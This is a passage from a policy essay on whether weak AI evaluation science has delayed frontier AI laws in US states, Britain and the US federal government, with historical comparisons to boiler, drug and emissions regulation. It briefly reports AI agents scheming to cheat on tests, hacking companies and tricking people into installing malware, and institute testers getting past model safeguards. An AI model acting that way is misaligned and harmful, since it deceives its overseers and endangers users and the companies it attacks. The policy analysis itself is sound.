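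What remained resembles California's law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already found in July that the most significant state bills centered on transparency. SB 53, the RAISE Act and a Michigan bill would all have required large developers to publish their safety protocols, and leading companies were already publishing some of that information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as "substantially harmonized". The audit is the main exception, so it is the best place to look for why these legislatures differed.

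The legislatures all had access to the same auditors. Illinois had the advantage of acting last, after developers had adjusted to two similar laws. It may also have had less to fear from offending the industry than California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Bos warned that frontier development would leave Illinois, but the law would still cover a company that moved its development elsewhere if it deployed or operated models in the state.

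### Massachusetts and the outside evaluators

The Massachusetts Senate went further in July 2026 with *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment to an economic development bill. The amendment would require large developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit like Illinois's and to have outsiders evaluate their frontier models for catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. The evaluators would get access to the developer's most capable models and could question its staff. They would assess each type of risk themselves, including how far the models can automate AI research, and would have to state whether they disagreed with the developer's published risk report.

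In the biological weapons example, the Illinois auditor would check the date on the test's approval, while the Massachusetts evaluator would have to judge whether the test was any good. In *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, Ryan (2026) reports that Donnie Fowler of OpenAI similarly likened the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it.

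If weak evaluation science led legislators to postpone or weaken regulation, this clause should have been among the first they dropped. Instead, the Senate passed it with an early date of 1 January 2027 for developers already covered long enough. The attorney general would have a year from the act's effective date to produce a plan that includes standards for who is qualified to evaluate, along with possible licensing and funding for new evaluators, so evaluations could begin before those standards were set. Capacity would also be a serious problem. If the law covered five developers, it would require at least 15 rounds of evaluation a year, and METR already cannot cover every release.

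The Senate could accept weak tests partly because the results have little legal effect. Ryan reports that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development. The text sets no pass mark, and a developer does not break the law when an evaluator disagrees with it. A regulator only has to check whether the company hired a suitable evaluator and gave it access. Bad tests would make the published reports less useful, and perhaps falsely reassuring, but they would not lead to an unjust fine or a wrongly blocked model. Senator Barry Finegold, the sponsor of the AI provisions, had earlier proposed something closer to SB 1047. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* summarises that bill as requiring developers to assess their largest models themselves and requiring a kill switch for the highest-risk models.

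The Massachusetts House voted 148 to 2 for its version of the economic development bill, a $561 million package (Katzen, 2026, *Beacon Hill Roll Call*). The House version contained no frontier AI provisions. Representative Cusack of Braintree had offered a similar text, *Amendment #166 to H5562* (Massachusetts Legislature), which would have required compliance audits and outside evaluations from July 2027. The two chambers worked on the same bill in the same month, with the same evaluation science, and reached different results. Governor Maura Healey's original proposal had also lacked the safeguards, and Ryan notes that she and other leaders were trying to build up the region's AI industry. This suggests that economic competition played a part, though it does not establish why the House left the clause out.

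The provision may now fail because legislators run out of time, a reason unrelated to AI. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that negotiators from both chambers have had the bill since 30 July and were still negotiating on 3 December. If they do not agree by 5 January 2027, when the session ends, the bill lapses. It is one of 12 bills in such talks, and the House's budget chair said that legislators might not finish them all. If the bill lapses, that would not be evidence that weak evaluation science blocks AI laws.

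### Congress and the limits on state law

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require large frontier developers to publish risk frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for safety violations. For three years, it would also override state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. Trahan's office said in a document that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and listed auditing among the standards that belong at the federal level.

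In July, members of the House introduced a separate bill drawn from the draft. It proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Members of both parties in Congress therefore supported audits within a year of when California decided to drop them.

The critics Roll Call quotes objected to the draft's limit on state law, not to the immaturity of AI auditing. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Conflict between levels of government is one of the rival explanations for delay, and in Congress it seems to have been a bigger obstacle than weak evaluation science.

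Federal inaction has been a reason for states to legislate. When he signed Illinois's SB 315, Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Finegold also thinks regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). The Illinois law lets a developer comply by following designated federal rules instead, but only if those rules require audits at least roughly as strict as the state's own.

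### Virginia's study and Colorado's delay

Outside California and the EU, Virginia offers the strongest evidence that weak evaluation science leads legislators to postpone or weaken regulation. As introduced, its SB 384 would have let organisations that assess AI systems apply for a state licence, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026). The version that passed only orders a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) requires the commission to consider, among other things, whether there are "identifiable and measurable metrics to determine levels of risk", and to report by 1 November 2026.

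Virginia's legislators asked almost exactly the question that a legislature worried about measurement should ask, and gave the commission a deadline. The licence they deferred was a voluntary one for organisations, so the original bill would have imposed much less on developers than a compulsory audit. Industry pressure is therefore a less obvious explanation for the delay than it is for SB 53. The advocacy group Fathom (2026), which also sponsored California's SB 813, celebrated the study as the first state law to advance its idea of independent verification. The most likely alternative explanation is the cost to the state of running the licensing scheme, which the commission must estimate. If the commission finds usable metrics, whether legislators take up licensing again will be good evidence of why they waited.

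Colorado's legislature delayed a different type of law. In 2024 it passed a bill imposing duties on companies that make or use AI for high-risk decisions, including those about jobs and loans. The duties were to start in February 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but worried about its effect on the industry and about a patchwork of state laws. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the start to June 2026, after negotiators failed to agree on how to divide responsibility between the companies that make AI systems and those that use them. It has since revised the law. The Consumer Technology Association told the sponsor of Illinois's bill that the revision followed "implementation challenges".

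That phrase could include the difficulty of testing for bias. But the original law relied mainly on reasonable care and on impact assessments that companies carry out themselves, and neither requires an agreed metric to begin. CTA also had a motive to stress the trouble because it was asking Illinois to wait and see how other states fared. Better tests would not have settled who should pay when a bank uses another company's biased software. Colorado's legislators seem to have postponed the law over cost and liability, which shows that weak evaluation science need not be a major reason for delaying an AI law.

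### The cases compared

The table adds the California and EU cases for comparison. Where a clause passed, the last two columns give reasons for passing it.

| Case | Measurement-dependent clause | Fate | Stated reason | Likeliest rival reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly audit of compliance | Became law; starts in 2028 | Congress had not acted | Leading developers supported the bill |
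| New York, RAISE Act | Yearly audit | Removed | None reported | Industry pressure |
| Massachusetts Senate | Outside evaluation at least every 120 days | Passed; in conference | AI is moving fast | Anthropic wanted it |
| Massachusetts House | Outside evaluation at least every 180 days | Left out of the House bill | None reported | Economic competition |
| US Congress | Audits of frontier developers | Draft in June 2026, bill in July | Need for a federal framework | Wish to limit state laws |
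| Virginia, SB 384 | State licences for verification bodies | Replaced by a study | Feasibility, including whether metrics exist | Cost to the state |
| Colorado | Duties to prevent bias in high-risk decisions | Postponed, then revised | Implementation problems | Dispute over liability |
| California, SB 53 | Yearly audit against the developer's own protocol | Deferred to 2030, then removed | Too few auditors, then opposition | Industry pressure |
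| EU, high-risk systems | Accuracy, robustness and related duties | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Late standards and authorities | Competitiveness |

Illinois is a counterexample to the claim that a lack of auditors and standards always causes deferral. That lack may still have been the deciding factor in Virginia, and it probably influenced the design of the Illinois audit, which doesn't require auditors to do what nobody can yet do reliably.

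The nine rows also contain less information than they seem to, because legislatures copy each other. Massachusetts and Illinois, for example, use the same wording on what makes an auditor competent. Between California's deletion and Illinois's vote, more states legislated, developers took new positions and the models improved, so no one can isolate a single cause.

The table also shows no release limit that became law. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the heaviest approaches to frontier models have "failed to gain traction" in the states, while moderate ones have become law. Either weak science or industry pressure would explain the absence of release limits, so comparing states is most useful for audits,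 where legislatures disagreed.

Strict liability needs no test before release, yet Illinois's law expressly creates no private right to sue, and SB 53 created no new liability. This is slight evidence that industry pressure explains the omissions better than weak evaluation science does, although it is possible that neither sponsor wanted a liability clause.

### What changed by 2026

Proposals for outside checks became more ambitious while evaluation science still lagged behind the models. By May 2026, the leading models were too capable for METR's time-horizon tasks to measure well. Better measurement therefore does not seem to have driven the laws, since the tests should have improved first if it had.

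Some developers changed their position much more. In 2024 Anthropic expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but it wanted to develop the system gradually. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes its reason, which was largely about measurement: "it's not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the essay *Policy on the AI exponential* that it was time for binding rules. He wanted qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He based his proposal on the US aviation regulator and argued that the release of models that fell short should be "blocked or reversed".

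Amodei's reason for acting was that risks which once seemed abstract were now "clearly here". The passages the committee quotes contain no claim that testing had matured in those two years. Anthropic had changed its mind about the problem's urgency and was willing to build the law on imperfect tests.

Anthropic published a policy framework alongside the essay. It has an outside evaluator review whether a developer's risk report gives adequate information, is analytically rigorous and makes only appropriate redactions, and state any disagreement with the report's claims. The Massachusetts Senate amendment and Cusack's amendment in the House list the same four points in the same order and in much the same words, so the drafters very likely worked from Anthropic's framework or from a common source. They did not include the power to block a release. Anthropic has an interest in what it supports,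 since it has already let METR assess its work and would have less to change than a rival that had not.

The NYU Stern Center reports that both companies endorsed the Illinois bill, so OpenAI accepted a compulsory audit of compliance. But it opposed the Massachusetts evaluations and wanted other states to follow Illinois. According to Ryan, OpenAI warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people, and Fowler added that inconsistent state rules create confusion rather than safety. The amendment ties evaluations to the calendar and to risk reports, not to releases, so it is unclear how much they would delay a launch.

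These arguments don't rely on the weakness of the tests. Trade associations did cite that weakness against the Illinois audit, which needs little evaluation science. The Massachusetts evaluations need a great deal, but OpenAI's reported case against them was about speed and consistency. If doubts about measurement were driving the opposition, they should have been most prominent in Massachusetts.

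Incidents probably mattered too, but the timing limits what they can explain. *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026) cites recent reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. The signatories are the lead sponsors of the New York, Illinois and California laws, so their statement is good evidence of what worries legislators who favour regulation. However, they wrote it in September 2026, two months after Pritzker had signed SB 315, so it may help predict the next round of bills but is weak evidence about the last one. Public concern calls for the same caution, because although it was growing by then, none of the main sponsors gave it as the reason for a particular clause.

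Political change therefore explains the 2026 laws better than improved measurement does. But evaluations can also change the politics. A convincing demonstration that a model can do something dangerous may persuade a legislator or a chief executive that waiting is too risky. Such research could lead to earlier laws even if nobody produces a score precise enough to write into one.

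## Whether AI safety institutes prepare the way for law or stand in for it

If weak evaluation science is holding back AI law, AI safety institutes should help legislation come sooner, because they develop tests and train people to run them. A government that waits for their work would then have a good reason to postpone its rules, and the delay would be temporary.

An institute could also reduce the pressure on a minister to pass a law, because the minister can point to a respected laboratory that already tests the leading models. This can happen even if the minister is sincere and the institute's staff would welcome legislation.

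If an institute prepares the way for law, the original reason for waiting should weaken as the institute gets better at testing, and a bill should follow. If it stands in for law, testing should expand without a bill, and ministers should start giving other reasons for the delay. Britain is the best place to check because its government stated in writing early on what it was waiting for.

### What Britain was waiting for

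Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Three months later, the Conservative government accepted in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) that every country would eventually need AI legislation, "once understanding of risk has matured". It argued that binding rules introduced too soon could miss the real risks, go out of date or stifle innovation. The institute's task was to fill the gap in knowledge about risk.

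The government did not promise that the institute would produce a safety test. The institute was not a regulator, and it would not declare any system safe, because "it is not clear that available techniques could justify such a definitive determination".

The same document set out what would persuade ministers to legislate. They would have to conclude that:

- existing measures against the risks were no longer adequate;
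- they had found targeted interventions that would work;
- they could not rely on every company to carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- a law would not unduly dampen innovation and competition.

Better evaluations would help with the first two conditions. The other three concern how companies behave, what the law already covers and what a rule would cost. So even in 2024, when the government gave immature science as its main reason, better science alone would not have been enough. The government already thought it could decide whom to regulate, because training compute and benchmark results together predicted capabilities "reasonably well".

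### The bill that did not appear

Labour won the general election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, from the Tony Blair Institute, cites press reports that the planned bill would make the companies' existing voluntary commitments legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into a body at arm's length from ministers.

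Neither step needed much evaluation science. One of the commitments was to give the institute priority access to models, and a court doesn't need to know how dangerous a model is to decide whether a company handed it over. There was also a clear reason to make that promise binding. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs reported in 2024 that some developers had not given the institute access for testing before release, despite their agreement at the Bletchley summit.

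The government never introduced the bill. In February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary said that the new name better reflected the team's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, and that its work did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

Meanwhile, the institute's testing expanded. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that it had evaluated all the main recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that no other country outside the United States had this access before release, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the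 future of the workforce* (2026).

### Testing without the power to stop a release

The institute used this access to test Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch in 2026. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer said that the institute had found ways around the models' safeguards, including weaknesses that could let a user extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister did not dispute this, but replied that the government had used the testing to advise companies and regulators on their defences. That advice was a real benefit and needed no legal power.

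The United States then intervened in a way that Britain could not. Peers said that the White House, acting under existing law because of security flaws, had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to withdraw the models from users who were not US citizens. The models were unavailable worldwide by the time of the debate. Nobody in the debate suggested that American officials had needed a precise score before acting.

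Evaluators can already show convincingly that a safeguard fails, so in June the institute lacked legal power more than it lacked better science. A law that supplied this power would still be hard to draft. In 2025 the institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, so a rule that blocked release whenever a safeguard failed would have blocked them all. Drafters would have to specify how easy an attack must be, or how harmful its result must be, for a failed safeguard to block release.

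The institute also has limited time to test. At the July hearing, the MP Charlie Maynard said that its results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were only interim and came from a "compressed testing window", and that the institute could not verify how well the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked. Narayan disputed that the testing had been inadequate and offered to send the committee more detail. But a developer that grants access voluntarily can also decide how long that access lasts. If the developer changes the safeguards in the final week, the institute may have tested a version the public never uses.

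Outsiders also find it hard to check the institute's work. The institute publishes some findings, but in January 2026 the government declined to say which companies had given it early access to their latest models, saying that it "does not give a running commentary" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In April it put the total number of models tested at more than 30, the same figure it had given six months earlier, so outsiders can learn little from it about how much testing took place in between.

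A law can produce evidence, although the 2024 plan was to gather evidence first and legislate afterwards. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes California's SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, because it makes companies disclose the evidence behind their safety practices and lets government bodies verify their claims. A duty to give the institute access for a fixed number of weeks would work similarly. It would mainly improve the science that Britain said it was waiting for.

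### New reasons for the same delay

Ministers' reasons for not legislating changed as the institute's abilities grew.

| Date | Reason for having no frontier AI law yet | Would better evaluations remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Understanding of the risks has not matured | Yes |
| April 2026 | Regulators should oversee most AI where people use it | No |
| June 2026 | Sector regulators know the risks and remedies best | No |
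| July 2026 | Voluntary access works, and a switch to legal duties must prove itself against it | No |
| September 2026 | Britain lacks the data centres to build superintelligence, and copyright law already prevents it | No |
| November 2026 | Countries should agree on principles first | Only partly |

The most revealing reason came in July, when Narayan told MPs that Britain had kept its "very tenuous" access to models through "capability, not statute". He did not rule out a statutory footing later. But by 2026 the success of the institute, which in 2024 was supposed to supply the knowledge for a law, had become an argument for managing without one.

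His argument has some force, because none of the three companies is incorporated in Britain or trains its models there, and they might respond to a clumsy law by withdrawing cooperation. He also pointed out that Britain has no authority over capable models that Chinese developers publish for anyone to download. That is a good objection to relying on a power to stop releases, but a weaker one to imposing duties on companies that sell in Britain, since Illinois and the EU both regulate frontier developers based elsewhere.

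The September reason is much weaker. Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", arguing that it was already effectively illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said the minister was overstating the law (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*). A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the copyright owners, which is not a ban. Even a real ban on domestic development would not cover models that companies build abroad and sell in Britain.

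Pressure for a law was growing by then. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The report was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress. The institute does not work on these, so it will not produce the evidence that this bill would need, however much its testing for biological weapons improves. Nine days after the report, Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of another committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In its formal reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing regulators.

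Britain's latest reason for waiting is that international principles should come before a national AI law, as Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). He hopes the G20 countries will agree a "Manchester Compact" at their November 2027 summit, although he accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards sooner. There is no timetable for a bill. If Britain waits for the summit before drafting one, it is unlikely to have a law in force before 2028, at least four years after it said it was waiting for the science.

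At Burnham's request, the institute published a letter that day about the growing risks. In it, the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham treated this kind of ignorance as a reason for urgent international action, whereas the government had treated it in 2024 as a reason to wait.

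These shifts suggest but do not prove that immature science was not the main obstacle. Britain had three prime ministers between the first reason and the last, and a new government can give different reasons from its predecessor. The later reasons are also compatible with each other, so ministers may have held several of them all along. But Narayan gave all three of the April, July and September reasons, and better tests would not have addressed any of them.

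In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. They listed ten gaps in the law, including the lack of any power to halt deployment. If they are right, Britain has met at least the government's own conditions about voluntary measures and existing powers. Closing at least four of the gaps (access to models, incident reporting, liability and whistleblower protection) would take little or no progress in measurement. Closing another requires a political decision about which risks are acceptable, which testing cannot settle.

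The British record since 2024 mostly fits the account in which the institute stands in for law. The institute has given ministers a reason to do without a law, but it has also given supporters of one some of their best arguments. It helped to write a government report, which Maynard quoted at the July hearing, concluding that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" without government intervention. Narayan answered that this scenario was unlikely but that he took it very seriously. The institute may yet prepare the way for law, since Burnham has asked it to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

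### What joint testing could add to a legal standard

Burnham's plan depends on countries agreeing how to test models, and the institutes have some practice at this. Ten founding members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Singapore, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that drops "safety" and describes a narrower aim of improving testing methods. The network cannot make rules for its members or for companies.

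In one of its joint exercises, led by Singapore, participants from nine members tested whether the safeguards of two models worked in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to break the safeguards. An AI system and human reviewers then judged the models' answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the AI judge's reliability also varied. The participants concluded that testers needed translations suited to the local culture, better-tested instructions for the AI judge and clearer guidelines for the human reviewers.

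These details could decide whether a model passes a legal test. Suppose a law requires a model to refuse at least 95% of 200 requests for help with violent crime. The AI judge counts 190 refusals, exactly 95%, so the model passes. The human reviewers decide that six of those answers apologized and then gave useful help, which leaves 184 refusals, or 92%, so the model fails. The model might also pass in English and fail in Telugu. A legal standard would have to specify the languages, the translations and the method of judging, and a joint exercise is a good way to identify these choices before a company's lawyers can exploit any left open.

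This would help where tests exist but nobody has agreed which one to use. It would not establish that 95% is safe enough, or that refusing test prompts prevents crime. The exercise also avoided the access problem, because anyone could download the two models. The institutes would need the developer's consent to repeat it on an unreleased model.

### The American centre

The United States founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 within NIST, the federal standards agency. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements to let the institute test their models before and after release. For a while the institute seemed to be preparing the way for law. Supporters and opponents of California's SB 1047 both referred to federal guidance on testing, and Governor Newsom mentioned the institute's unfinished work in his veto message.

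About eight months after that veto, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its tasks were to be the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. A body with that second task is unlikely to design binding rules. By November 2026 it had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes the centre as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research.

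The current federal arrangement for testing is also voluntary. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an executive order asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release. In August 2026 the White House finished a framework for testing these models' hacking abilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects the framework to incidents a few weeks earlier in which AI agents broke into companies' systems. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date when testing would begin. The framework was still unpublished in September.

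Some of this secrecy may be justified, since a detailed test of hacking ability could help hackers. But legislators cannot write a test into law if they have never seen it, and state legislators have no more access to these tests than the public does. A legislature that had followed Newsom's lead and waited for the federal institute would now be waiting for a body that has stopped publishing.

Putting the centre in statute could make it more dependable, because its mission would be harder for an administration to change. In 2024 committees in both chambers of Congress approved bills to do this, but neither became law. According to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026), the draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would write existing federal AI programmes into law. A statutory mission alone would not give the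 centre a right to see models, a minimum testing period or a duty to publish.

The American record fits neither account well. The centre prepared the way for law only briefly, and little of what it has learned since is available to legislators. The White House has offered voluntary testing while no binding federal rule exists, which resembles standing in for law. But the centre does not seem to be holding Congress back, since the main dispute there is over limits on state law. California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier laws without waiting for the centre's tests, and the White House used other powers when it wanted to withdraw a model.

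## Safety laws that came before reliable measurement

The US Congress regulated steamboat boilers, medicines, car exhaust and crash protection before anyone had settled how to check compliance, as state legislatures have since done with AI. Sometimes the law led people to develop the missing tests, and sometimes it failed or stalled for years. If legislation can lead to good tests, the lack of them is a weaker reason to postpone an AI law than it seems.

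### Steamboat boilers

In the 1820s steamboat boilers kept exploding, and engineers disagreed about why. Some people blamed careless crews, while others thought water inside the boiler broke down into gases that blew up. *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008), a history of American government in the decades after Andrew Jackson became president, describes how the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. Its researchers, who reported in 1836, disproved the popular theories and showed that a boiler could explode violently without a sudden rise in pressure.

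The Institute also drafted a bill whose main safeguards included a hydrostatic test, in which an inspector fills the boiler with water and raises the pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or splits during the test instead of exploding. The Institute wanted every boiler to withstand three times its normal working pressure.

Congress therefore had a usable test when it passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* in 1838, but it left the test out. Inspectors only had to give their opinion on whether a boiler was "sound and fit for use". Boats travelled long distances, so owners could choose the most lenient inspector along the route. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) consider even a thorough visual inspection essentially useless without a water test.

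The 1838 act relied mostly on punishment after an accident. An explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and crew members whose carelessness killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour. Mashaw reports only 18 federal prosecutions in the first decade. Nine ended in conviction, and in six of those the defendant later escaped some or all of the penalty. Congress also made owners replace steering ropes with iron rods or chains, but dropped the requirement in 1843 because the change made boats so hard to manoeuvre.

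After more disasters, Congress tried again. The table compares the 1838 act with the U.S. Congress' amending act of 1852.

| | 1838 act | 1852 act |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler test | Inspector's opinion | Water pressure at one and a half times the working pressure |
| Highest working pressure | No limit | 110 pounds per square inch for a standard new high-pressure boiler |
| Inspectors' pay | $5 from the owner for each inspection | Fixed pay from the government |
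| Engineers | Owner must hire skilled ones | Inspectors license them every year |
| Power to write further rules | Nobody has it | Nine supervising inspectors, meeting at least yearly |

The 1852 test was half as demanding as the one the Franklin Institute had proposed, and Mashaw finds no scientific reason for the reduction. The test also missed a common cause of explosions. A boiler that held cold water at 165 pounds could still burst if the engineer let the water run low and the iron overheated. Congress addressed this danger without a better test by requiring crews to keep the water above a set level. Crews who failed to do so were fined, and also faced prison if an explosion followed.

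The supervising inspectors first met in October 1852, two months after the act passed, and chose the type of pump for the water test within days. By January, when the act took effect, they had also written a substantial set of rules on licensing and navigation.

Newspapers reported 1,571 deaths in the five years before the act. In the five years after it, 315 deaths were recorded on the western rivers, about 80% fewer. But in the late 1850s newspapers reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. If newspapers had exaggerated as much before 1852, the fall was about 60%.

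Langlois and colleagues found that explosions per million person-miles on the western rivers had already fallen by about nine-tenths between 1825 and 1852, as builders and crews learned from experience. The 1838 act had no detectable effect on this trend, but the 1852 act did. In 1853 the rate was 77% below what the earlier trend predicted, and in 1860 it was 42% below. The 1852 act therefore seems to have sped up an improvement that was already happening. These estimates come from a first draft and depend on extending the earlier trend, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

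Historians disagree about why safety improved. Langlois and colleagues emphasise the water test, while Mashaw credits the permanent inspectors and their power to make rules. The two explanations are compatible, because the test had been available since 1836 but did little for safety until the law required salaried officials to carry it out. *Not Originally Intended*, a review of a book by Mashaw in the Claremont Review of Books, questions whether the inspection service was such a success. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the failure of a patented safety guard that the Treasury introduced after the act.

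A lack of measurement does not explain why the 1838 act was weak. Congress had the Franklin Institute's results, and France had been using more advanced boiler rules since 1823. Mashaw concludes that spectacular explosions in 1837 and 1838, rather than the research, moved Congress to act at all.

### Proof that medicines work

A 1938 law required American drug companies to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. An application took effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) intervened. Companies had filed about 13,000 applications by 1962, according to the FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments*.

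The drug amendments of 1962 required companies to prove that a drug was effective before selling it. The FDA now had to approve each drug, whereas before a drug could go on sale unless the agency objected. The evidence of effectiveness had to come from "adequate and well-controlled" studies by qualified experts.

Researchers already knew how to run such a study. In the 1940s British doctors had tested the antibiotic streptomycin on tuberculosis patients in a randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to receive the treatment or not. This makes the two groups similar on average, so a large difference in recovery is probably due to the drug. But in 1962 there was no settled legal standard for an adequate trial, including how many patients a company needed and whether a comparison with past patients was good enough.

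The FDA worked out its standard of evidence for new drugs after the 1962 law had passed. By 1970 it expected companies to submit controlled trials, and its own history describes "substantial refinements" to the standard since 1962. Companies paid for most of the measurement because they could not sell a new drug without it. Global Health NOW describes the result as an explosion in the number of clinical trials.

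The amendments also covered drugs already on sale. In 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to judge whether drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 worked. The Academy's panels mostly reviewed existing evidence, although Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024) describes this as retroactive testing. The FDA then decided what to do about each drug, and the process lasted into the 1980s. The FDA says thousands of prescription products have left the market since 1962, although the review was not responsible for all of them. The EU's exemption for high-risk AI systems already on the market is more lenient than the amendments were.

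Progress in measurement had little to do with the passage of the 1962 amendments. Thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had kept it off the market by asking for more data under the existing safety law. Although the disaster concerned a drug's safety rather than its effectiveness, it gave Senator Estes Kefauver the support he needed for stricter rules, including proof of effectiveness. Both houses passed the amendments unanimously, according to the FDA, even though the effectiveness rule depended heavily on measurement and there was no agreed standard of measurement.

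The amendments had drawbacks too. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that they had sharply reduced the number of new drugs without making those drugs noticeably better. Other economists have disputed how much of the fall the law caused, but requiring evidence before a product is sold will delay some good products as well as bad ones.

### Car exhaust

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90% cut in emissions from new cars by 1975. *Milestones*, a timeline by the Environmental Protection Agency, gives the limits as 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. Nitrogen oxides had to fall to 0.4 grams per mile a year later.

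Regulators could already measure these gases. California and the federal government had adopted emission rules in the 1960s, as Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act* describes. A technician could run a car on rollers through a set driving pattern, collect the exhaust and analyse it. The EPA revised this existing procedure for 1972 models and again for 1975 models.

Carmakers lacked an engine or filter that could meet the limits at a reasonable cost. The act was therefore a technology-forcing law, meaning it set a requirement that no product on the market could meet so that companies would develop one that could. *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, published by MECA, a trade association for makers of emission controls, says that legislators knew the technology did not yet exist and hoped the deadline would lead companies to develop it.

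The engineer Eugene Houdry had invented a rudimentary catalytic converter, a device that turns exhaust gases into less harmful ones, by the late 1950s, although the EPA's *Highlights from the Clean Air Act 40th Anniversary* lists catalysts among technologies "not known in 1970". More accurately, nobody had made them ready for mass production, partly because no one was required to. According to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, the government accused carmakers of conspiring for years to keep such technology off the market, and the case ended in a settlement. If the accusation was right, carmakers were partly responsible for the lack of ready technology, and waiting for it before regulating would have rewarded them for the delay.

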